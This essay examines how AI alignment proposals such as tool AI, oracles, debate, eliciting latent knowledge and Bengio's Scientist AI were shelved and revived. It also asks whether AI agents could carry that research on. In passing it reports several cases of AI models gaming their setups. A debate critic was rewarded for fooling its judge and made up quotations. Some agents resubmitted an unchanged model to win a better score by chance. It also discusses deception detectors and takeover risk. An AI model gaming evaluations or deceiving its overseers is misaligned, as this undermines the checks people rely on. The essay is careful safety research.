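The missing citations make independent discovery likely but don't prove it, since informal essays leave out most of their sources. Bengio could also have picked up the idea indirectly. He recommended Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, and in 2017 Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, funded AI safety research at Bengio's institute in Montreal. Neither connection shows that anyone had told him about tool AI.

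By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were drawing on the older work in their project. They cite the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom and two others on oracles. One of those two, a 2017 paper by Babcock and colleagues, inspired what they call "counter-factual disconnection". That passage does not mention the counterfactual oracle, which also dates from 2017, although the two ideas look closely related.

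These citations don't show what Bengio knew in 2023, because he then had three years to read the older papers and work with people who already knew them. For example, Michael Cohen, who co-wrote both the 2026 paper and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), had helped to design an AI confined to a sealed room with its operator in 2019. Most likely, Bengio reached the basic restriction himself and the group later borrowed some of its safeguards from earlier work. The 2023 essay doesn't discuss forecasts that change what they predict, the problem for which the older work on counterfactuals is most useful.

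### Debate for accuracy

In the same month as Bengio's essay, Yilun Du and colleagues published another kind of debate, in which several copies of a language model answered the same question, read one another's answers and revised their own over a few rounds until they agreed. The researchers wanted to reduce mistakes in arithmetic, reasoning and factual claims. No human judged the debate, and the copies were not assigned sides to defend or rewarded for defeating one another.

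Du and colleagues called this a "society of minds" approach, a phrase that recalls Marvin Minsky's theory of intelligence as the joint work of many simple agents. This suggests a source other than the 2018 debate paper. They cited that paper as related work, so they knew about it by the time they published, but they may well have reached their method without it. Asking several models and letting them compare answers is an obvious thing to try once models can read each other's output.

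Whatever its origin, this method doesn't revive the 2018 proposal, because no copy gains by exposing another's mistake. If all the copies share a misconception, they can agree on it in the first round.

### How ELK lost its author

Papers can misattribute an idea within a few years of its appearance. In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mallen and colleagues had "formally introduced" the ELK problem in 2023 and had proposed contrast-consistent search. Both statements are wrong. ARC named the problem in 2021, and even EleutherAI, Mallen's own organisation, credits ARC. Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search in 2022. *MechELK* cites neither work.

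Merton called this mistake the "palimpsestic syndrome", after manuscripts that were scraped clean and written over. People credit an idea to the writer they first read it in and overlook the earlier version. The error was easy to make here because Mallen and colleagues put "eliciting latent knowledge" in their title. Park and colleagues also changed the method's name slightly, to "Contrastive Consistency Search", as can happen when people learn of an idea second-hand.

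Other references in the paper are wrong. For representation engineering, a way to steer a model by changing its activations, Park and colleagues cite a paper about adversarial attacks. Their results also call for caution, because they give contrast-consistent search an average accuracy of 78.5%, but the six figures in their results table average 74.0%.

Losing the source may have affected Park and colleagues' method as well as their citation. ARC's problem concerns questions whose answers the overseers don't know, but Park and colleagues' algorithm, as written, takes the correct answer as an input. It looks for features that make the model more likely to give that answer, strengthens them, and then checks whether the model gives it. This could help explain how a model stores a fact that people already know, but an overseer couldn't use it to learn something new. Anyone who had started from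 ARC's example of a diamond stolen from a vault would probably have noticed this limitation.

### What each route is worth

People often complain that rediscovery wastes time, and Bengio's essay partly supports this. He thought that AI scientists would let people avoid the alignment problem, much as Karnofsky had hoped in 2012 that tools would. Readers replied that once such a system existed, somebody could make it part of an agent with very little extra work. Critics of tool AI had raised a version of this objection years before. Bengio had foreseen that other people might build AI executives, but he treated this as a political problem to address through regulation and treaties.

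The delay was short in this case because a famous researcher like Bengio gets corrections within a day, while an unknown author might wait much longer. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that each line of Karnofsky's sketch stood for an unsolved problem. Starting afresh from machine learning, Bengio added a new element, a training target (the Bayesian posterior) with some early examples of networks that approximate it.

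When two people reach an idea independently, their agreement supports it only to the extent that they could have gone wrong in different ways. Karnofsky started from ordinary software such as Google Maps and Bengio from statistical inference, so they did not simply repeat each other's reasoning. But both may have been drawn to the same intuition, that a system which only answers questions can't do much harm. If that intuition is mistaken, more people reaching the idea because of it would add no support. Merton's explanation of multiple independent discoveries adds to this worry, since people who draw on a common stock of knowledge also inherit its errors.

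Researchers who deliberately revive an idea can start from its known problems, but they provide less independent support for it. The theorists working on debate began with the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had been unable to solve. However, Irving's work on debate at three employers still reflects one person's opinion of it, however well informed.

Bowman's decision to take up the proposal is better evidence for it, because he had no stake in the original and had several other proposals to choose from. He also knew about its weaknesses, which someone who finds an idea independently usually doesn't. An informed outsider who chooses an old proposal may therefore provide stronger evidence for it than someone who reinvents it.

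## Do the revived versions test the original problem or an easier one?

Most of the experiments on debate and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) test an easier problem than the original. Both proposals are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need known answers to tell whether a method worked. Nobody has published a test of Scientist AI's predictor, so the doubt there is about the design. LawZero plans to build the predictor into an agent, which the older oracle designs tried to avoid.

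### Comparing a test with the original claim

One can compare a test with the original claim in four steps:

1. State the claim as its authors made it.
2. List the conditions they attached to it.
3. Mark which conditions the new work keeps.
4. Work out what success or failure would show without the others.

Leaving out a condition can make a test easier in one way and harder in another. The 2022 debate studies by Parrish and colleagues used questions with known answers, which made the results easy to score, but the judges couldn't question anyone, which made it harder for the honest side to win. Their failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence against the full method.

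If a test is easier than the original problem in every respect, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of working on the original problem, and its chance of passing the easier test is 95% if it works and 70% if it doesn't. Passing raises the 30% to only about 37%, while failing lowers it to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, but the same imbalance appears whenever most methods that don't work on the original problem would still pass the test.

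| Case | Original condition | Most later work | Closest match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Training rewards debaters for winning | Fixed models or people argue once | Met in the 2026 training on mathematics |
| Debate | Each debater chooses its own answer | Experimenters assign the answers | Partly met in 2026: the solver chooses, but the critic has to attack |
| Debate | The judge is far weaker than the debaters | The judge can't see a text that the debaters can | Met best on visual puzzles, with fixed models |
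| Debate | The judge is a person, or a model trained to predict people's verdicts | People or ready-made models judge | Met with human judges, but without training the debaters |
| Debate | Nobody can check the answer directly | Experimenters know the answer | Not met |
| ELK | The method works however the model thinks | Researchers report average accuracy | Not met |
| ELK | People can't answer the hard questions | Every question has a reliable label | Not met |
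| ELK | The model knows something it doesn't report | Researchers train the model to err on cue | Met artificially |
| Scientist AI | The system has no goals of its own (from tool AI) | The predictor's training aims at this | Argued mathematically but not tested |
| Scientist AI | The system only answers questions (from oracle AI) | The predictor only answers | Dropped in the planned agent |

### Debate gets its training back

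In 2018, Irving and colleagues claimed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They hoped that, as a result, both agents would do best by telling the truth convincingly, self-play training would find this strategy, and the trained agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. An experiment with fixed models can provide evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, but not about what training finds.

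The 2026 experiments restore training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver and the critic learn only from a weaker judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers. Training both sides seems to have mattered, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. This conflicts with the unpublished finding that fixed critics may do better, so the value of adversarial training is still unsettled.

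These experiments restore the free choice of position for the solver but not for the critic, which earns a reward only when the judge rejects the solver's answer. Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage of their game that nobody gains by fooling the human, but the critic in the 2026 game gains by fooling the judge whenever the solver is right. The Google DeepMind researchers tried instructing the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

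When the small team that trained Qwen3 debaters let each side choose which solution to propose, the two debaters often proposed essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. Agreement on the truth is the eventual goal of the 2018 proposal, but an experimenter learns little from a debate without a real disagreement.

The judge in the DeepMind experiments was only slightly weaker than the debaters. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, while the solver reached 74.7% at its best. In another setup, the judge couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised this judge's accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge without a reply. But the arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered in capital letters.

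Elasky and colleagues tested a much larger gap in ability between debater and judge, but without training the models. In one pair, the debater could solve 62.5% of the visual puzzles and the judge only 12.5%, and debate helped that judge considerably. So far, researchers have tested training and very weak judges only in separate experiments.

The revived versions have also separated training from human judgement. In the 2018 proposal, the stand-in judge would have learned to predict a person's verdicts, while the DeepMind judge was an ordinary commercial model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives a reason to worry about this substitution. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real gain but still not far above guessing. Among the model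 judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started with much more knowledge, so their results aren't directly comparable with people's, but they give little reason to assume that what helps a model judge will help a person, or the reverse.

The same study tried combining several people's verdicts and giving some more weight than others, which Irving and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining model judges' verdicts significantly improved their accuracy.

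None of the revivals tests the original condition, in which the answer can't be checked. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* listed two open questions about debate: whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when statements aren't easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Quotations from a story and final answers to mathematics problems are both easy to check. Elasky and colleagues call the transfer to less clear-cut subjects a hypothesis, and the DeepMind researchers call it the most critical open question about their results.

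Some experiments relied on known answers more than others. Irving and colleagues warned that training the judge alongside the debaters would be a particularly bad test, because it assumes access to the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. Anthropic's 2023 trials did this, alternating between training the debaters and training the judge on correct verdicts. The 2018 rules would also let a debater win by showing that the question is too hard to settle, but in most experiments the judge must pick one of two answers, which rules this out.

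One DeepMind result bears directly on the original claim. The critic learned to judge solutions accurately when the researchers trained it with correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to judge solutions accurately was evidently not enough to persuade this judge, even in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or its verdicts too noisy, so a better judge might give a different result.

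### Average accuracy and the worst case in ELK

ARC asked for a way to train an AI to report what it knows "no matter how" training shapes its mind, and Friedl and colleagues take that phrase as the core of the problem. An average result over many examples can't establish that a method meets this requirement.

Results can vary widely even within one study. On hard questions, the best probe that Mallen and colleagues tested recovered an average of 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful behaviour, but 92% on sentiment, 49% on subtraction and 40% on a set of science questions. On two other sets, the gap was too small for the figures to be very informative. An overseer who relied on the average would trust the probe too much on the science questions.

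The difference between average and worst-case performance grows when a system searches for plans. Suppose a probe in ARC's vault catches 99.9% of plans that tamper with the camera, and the AI's search finds 100,000 such plans and ten honest ones that look equally good. The probe would miss 100 of the tampering plans. Even if it cleared all ten honest plans, about 91% of the remaining plans would end in theft. So a probe that is 99.9% reliable on a random sample can be wrong about most of the plans it clears.

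A good score also doesn't rule out ARC's human simulator, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe. In the models Mallen and colleagues trained, a probe could be tracking at least three things: the correct answer, the answer the model is about to give, or the answer a careful person would reach. The results on Bob's questions showed that the probes mostly track the correct answer rather than the one the model is about to give.

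The experiment can't distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that simulates a careful person. People can add two numbers and look up a fact, and the researchers had a correct label for every question, so a perfect version of either model would have scored equally well. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that people get wrong and the model gets right, and a way to check the answers.

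A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would think, but it doesn't have to if the language model has already done so. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can pick up the opinions of a character in the text, and a model trained on so much human writing probably represents what people in general believe.

### A predictor meant for an agent

Oracles were attractive because nobody knew how to give a powerful system safe goals. Does Scientist AI still address that concern? Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and their argument does not cover the safety of such a system.

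In this kind of system, any goal-seeking is supposed to happen in a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the predictor and that people can inspect. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Before the scaffold goes ahead, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms.

This arrangement addresses part of the old concern. If the safety argument for the predictor holds, no hidden goal inside the network will distort the estimates. But people still have to specify what the agent should achieve and which harms it must avoid, and a main reason oracles were proposed was that this is difficult. Written rules are easier to inspect than whatever a network has learned, but people can still overlook what a rule permits.

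Withholding output is also a weaker safeguard for an agent than for an oracle. The safety bound compares the risk of answering with the risk of withholding every answer, and an oracle that says nothing usually does little harm. But an agent that stops halfway through patching a hospital's computers could do more harm than one that finishes. Its designers would need a safe way to stop it at every stage, which the bound doesn't provide.

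*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests making the guardrail more cautious by estimating a range of probabilities and acting on the upper end. If the system may proceed only when the risk of harm is below 5%, a single estimate of 4% would allow the action, but a range of 1% to 8% would not. The system could then hold back or refer the decision to a person.

Scientist AI therefore stays close to the original problem only while people use it to answer questions or check another system's actions. A successful test of the predictor would also be encouraging for the planned agent, but it would mostly show that the predictor is accurate on typical questions. The agent's search, like the one in the vault, would tend to find the questions the predictor gets wrong.

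### Are the easier versions worth testing?

Researchers who use easier versions mostly give a practical reason. Mallen and colleagues point out that if human experts really struggled with the questions, nobody would have correct answers to measure progress against. Elasky and colleagues describe their experiment as testing "a narrower prerequisite" of the full safety case for debate. Easier tests also need fewer resources, reveal some failures early and produce tools that others can use.

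The record suggests that failures in easier tests are informative about the original problem. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters on physics puzzles revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments years before any model could debate. In DeepMind's early runs, a long-winded critic swayed its judge in mathematics, where bad arguments are easier for a judge to spot than in most subjects. There is little reason to expect less trouble with questions of policy or research strategy.

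The tools have been useful too, partly for correcting early optimism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) followed up on Mallen and colleagues' successful anomaly detector, using the same approach to training models, and got inconsistent results. Scores were typically very high on arithmetic, mixed on other subjects, and worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for the less capable Mistral 7B. Some of the low scores were the fault of the test rather than the detector, because the models had barely learned to misbehave. The paper concludes that finding out whether detection will work in practice requires benchmarks closer to the real task.

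Whether an easy test can refute a proposal depends on what the test leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues needed only simple questions and an invented character to show that consistency doesn't single out the truth, and harder questions would not have rescued the method. Debate is harder to refute with an easy test. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects in 2024, but they used fixed models, so supporters could reply that the missing training mattered. The DeepMind researchers now argue that debate's main benefit appears during training.

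The opposing worry is that people will mistake success on the easy version for progress on the hard one. Irving and colleagues noted that someone could accept that debate works for "cat vs. dog", as in their own game with photographs, and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a stronger case about lie detection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers currently lack such examples. They consider several ways around this and find them valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

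Such examples are scarce because a model that gives a wrong answer on instruction may not be deceiving anyone in the sense that matters. The DeepMind researchers told their solver to answer wrongly and found that training soon overrode the instruction. Before that, the solver sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead people for its own ends would presumably be harder to retrain and less likely to reveal what it was doing.

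Some people have made the mistake that critics fear. Examples include the early welcome for contrast-consistent search, whose most relevant result came from a single model, and the method of Park and colleagues, which needs the correct answer as an input. Recent papers on debate have been more careful. Elasky and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers both state which conditions they left out.

On this evidence, easier versions are worth testing mainly for the failures they reveal, and their successes deserve much less weight than they usually get. Researchers could make the tests harder and still score them against known answers by using questions that people settle only later. They could ask a model to predict the results of experiments, then score the probe or the debate on the cases where most experts turned out to be wrong. A human simulator would repeat the experts' mistake. Such questions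 would be slow to collect, and the model might not know the answers either, but they would test the method where people cannot yet judge the answer, which almost every experiment so far has left out.

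## Could a proposal shelved today be revived in time?

A revival can help only if it comes before the AI systems that the proposal addresses, and forecasters disagree about how soon those systems will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues that forecasts of this kind greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the error is growing.

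### Three years at the old pace

Suppose every shelved proposal has the same chance of returning each year, and half of them return within six years, which is roughly how long debate took to reach its first test on a language model. If m is the median wait, the share that returns within t years is

1 − 2<sup>−t/m</sup>.

With a median of six years before revival, a shelved proposal has about an 11% chance of being revived each year, and about 29% of proposals are revived within three years. If the pace of research triples, three years will contain as much research as nine did before, and about 65% will be revived in that time.

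| Time left | Median wait of 6 years | Median wait of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 29% |
| 3 years | 29% | 65% |
| 9 years | 65% | 96% |

These figures cover only the time a proposal takes to return, and it needs more work after that. Almost three years passed between the first debates with Claude 2 and the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. At that pace, a proposal with three years left would have to return almost immediately to be useful. At three times the pace, the later work would take about one year, leaving two years for the return, and half of the proposals would return in time.

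### Why past lags may mislead

Most of the measured lags include years of waiting for language models that could do what the proposals required. A proposal that researchers drop today for lack of staff or interest doesn't depend on that wait, so it could return much sooner. One that needs something still missing, such as the money to train Scientist AI's predictor, might take as long to return as the old ones did.

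Assuming a constant chance of revival also overstates the prospects of bad ideas, because it implies that every proposal eventually returns. If instead half never return and the rest have a 20% chance each year, about 24% of all proposals would return within three years. Fitting nine years of research into those three would raise the share to only 43%, and no speed-up could raise it above half.

Some evidence suggests that research is getting faster. METR, an independent research organisation, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration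 to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A company that does research faster also brings the deadline forward. If alignment and capabilities research both ran three times as fast, the three years left would shrink to one, and the share of proposals revived in time would still be 29%. The share would reach 65% only if work on old safety ideas sped up and the deadline didn't move.

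### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research can be worth doing even if people have no hope of finishing it for decades, because AI systems may be able to continue it. The better people already understand the subject, the better they can direct those systems. A half-finished theory gives people something specific to ask for. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

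The argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely. Nesov thought it applied especially to decision theory and agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents reason and pursue goals). Work on understanding or monitoring today's models has more obvious short-term uses. The same reasoning would also apply to a shelved alignment proposal with a good written record.

Several LessWrong commenters asked who would set the AI researchers to work on such ideas. Nikola Jurkovic thought that the leaders of AI companies would mostly decide, so an idea they don't respect would probably get no attention. John Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one company to keep selling access to nearly the best models, which would let outsiders pursue whatever they liked. Lucas Teixeira pointed out that the companies would still have far more computing power, and Thane Ruthenis pointed out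 that they might withhold models that had become too dangerous to release.

Events since then partly support Ruthenis's worry. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic are unreleased. Outsiders can still use strong models, but a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability if progress keeps accelerating.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, objected that distant theory takes time away from testing current models or working on policy. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. By that estimate, an hour of theory is worth choosing only if, given plenty of time, it would do more than ten times as much good as the alternative. He also warned that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will keep its value.

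His factor of ten is a guess, but the discount could plausibly be that large. For the work to help, AI has to become useful for research before it becomes dangerous, someone has to direct it to the idea, the idea has to be roughly right, and the human notes have to contain something the AI wouldn't quickly have worked out. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the work would help one time in 16.

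Other commenters doubted that people could trust AIs to do the research at all. That doubt matters more for a theory than for a program, because a subtly wrong theory may look fine to the people reading it. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for ideas where people can check the AIs' work.

### Which future to prepare for

The value of time spent on an old proposal also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much an effort would achieve if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

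People often say that short timelines offer the most leverage because the risk of AI takeover is higher and fewer people are prepared. Forethought replies in a note that longer timelines give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. Leverage also depends on how valuable the future would be if AI doesn't take over. The note's two authors estimated that such a future would be worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mostly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On the higher estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

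Forethought concludes that reducing takeover risk has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. It says experienced people who can start work at once should aim at the shorter end of that range and funders at the longer end, since money is hard to spend well quickly. Forethought has little confidence in its figures and says it might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

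This suggests that someone who already knows a shelved proposal well should return to it now or not count on short timelines at all. A funder has more reason to wait. Forethought expects that once AI can do a research job, funders will be able to run as many copies as they can afford, which has never been possible with human researchers.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show what AI agents can do with research problems, though neither had the agents take up an old proposal.

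*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

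On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Human researchers experienced in the subject supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

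Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human-written idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to count against Nesov's argument that unfinished human work will be valuable, but the agents got a score after every attempt, so a poor starting point did them little harm, and both groups had read the same literature. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten faults with scalable oversight and ELK, which they regard as hard to supervise. A good starting point may help much more on those problems, because an agent can't use trial and error to find a good direction.

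Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment that came closer to scalable oversight, in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones. That experiment was also an easier version of the original problem, because the researchers could still score the results automatically.

Without further direction, the agents mostly chose approaches that were already popular. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. In two extra runs, an agent could proceed only if a second model judged its idea sufficiently novel. The winning methods from these runs were more novel, but in a later audit one did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse. Agents on the research platform alphaXiv behaved similarly. According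 to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), they produced 936 studies in 12 weeks but often chose familiar subjects and small variations on existing tests. An agent told only to improve alignment will therefore probably not look for a neglected post from 2015.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave agents six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write their own papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

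The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their opening ideas resembled the authors' own. They made their mistakes when those ideas ran into problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data, found that they failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method had an advantage. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the real weaknesses, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

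The graders assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their own group were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A rerun of one question with a different model failed in much the same way, so the failure is less likely to have been a quirk of the setup.

Giving up too early is an especially bad habit for anyone reviving an old idea. After two studies of debate found no benefit, the group at New York University changed the design and tried again. An agent with the habits that Kirgis and colleagues describe might well have stopped there and reported that debate doesn't work.

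### What makes an idea easier to resume

A team that has to drop a proposal can make it easier to revive by leaving a written problem statement, which matters most when the original authors won't be there to correct misreadings. The statement should say what the overseers are assumed not to know, since newcomers easily miss that. ARC's story of the diamond in the vault makes this assumption obvious, but Park and colleagues, who didn't cite ARC's report, overlooked it.

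A record of failures is almost as useful, provided it gives the conditions. An AI agent that reads only that debate did not help might drop the subject, but a successor who also learns that the judges couldn't ask questions can see what to change. The record should also list what nobody has tried. The agents on alphaXiv gave failed experiments the same standing as successful ones, and human researchers could usefully do the same.

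Working code also saves time, but it probably matters less than it used to, because AI agents are best at engineering. Jurkovic reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and suggested postponing engineering-heavy projects until that kind of work took little effort.

A test is harder to replace. One commenter on Nesov's post thought the most important thing to prepare was a way to verify an approach, so that people could hand it over. The experiments by Chen and colleagues depended on such a test and show how much care it needs. Methods that agents tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so the researchers used several at once and kept another hidden. They still caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. For an old proposal, the test also has to keep the condition that made the original problem hard,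 or the agents will solve an easier problem instead.

How soon AI could help revive a proposal depends on what kind of work is missing. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Quantilizers mostly need an experiment, which today's AI agents could probably run within a week. ELK needs a test with questions that people can't answer, and someone would have to design that test before it could be run. Impact measures need a way to describe what an agent changes outside a gridworld, a conceptual problem that more computing power won't solve by itself.
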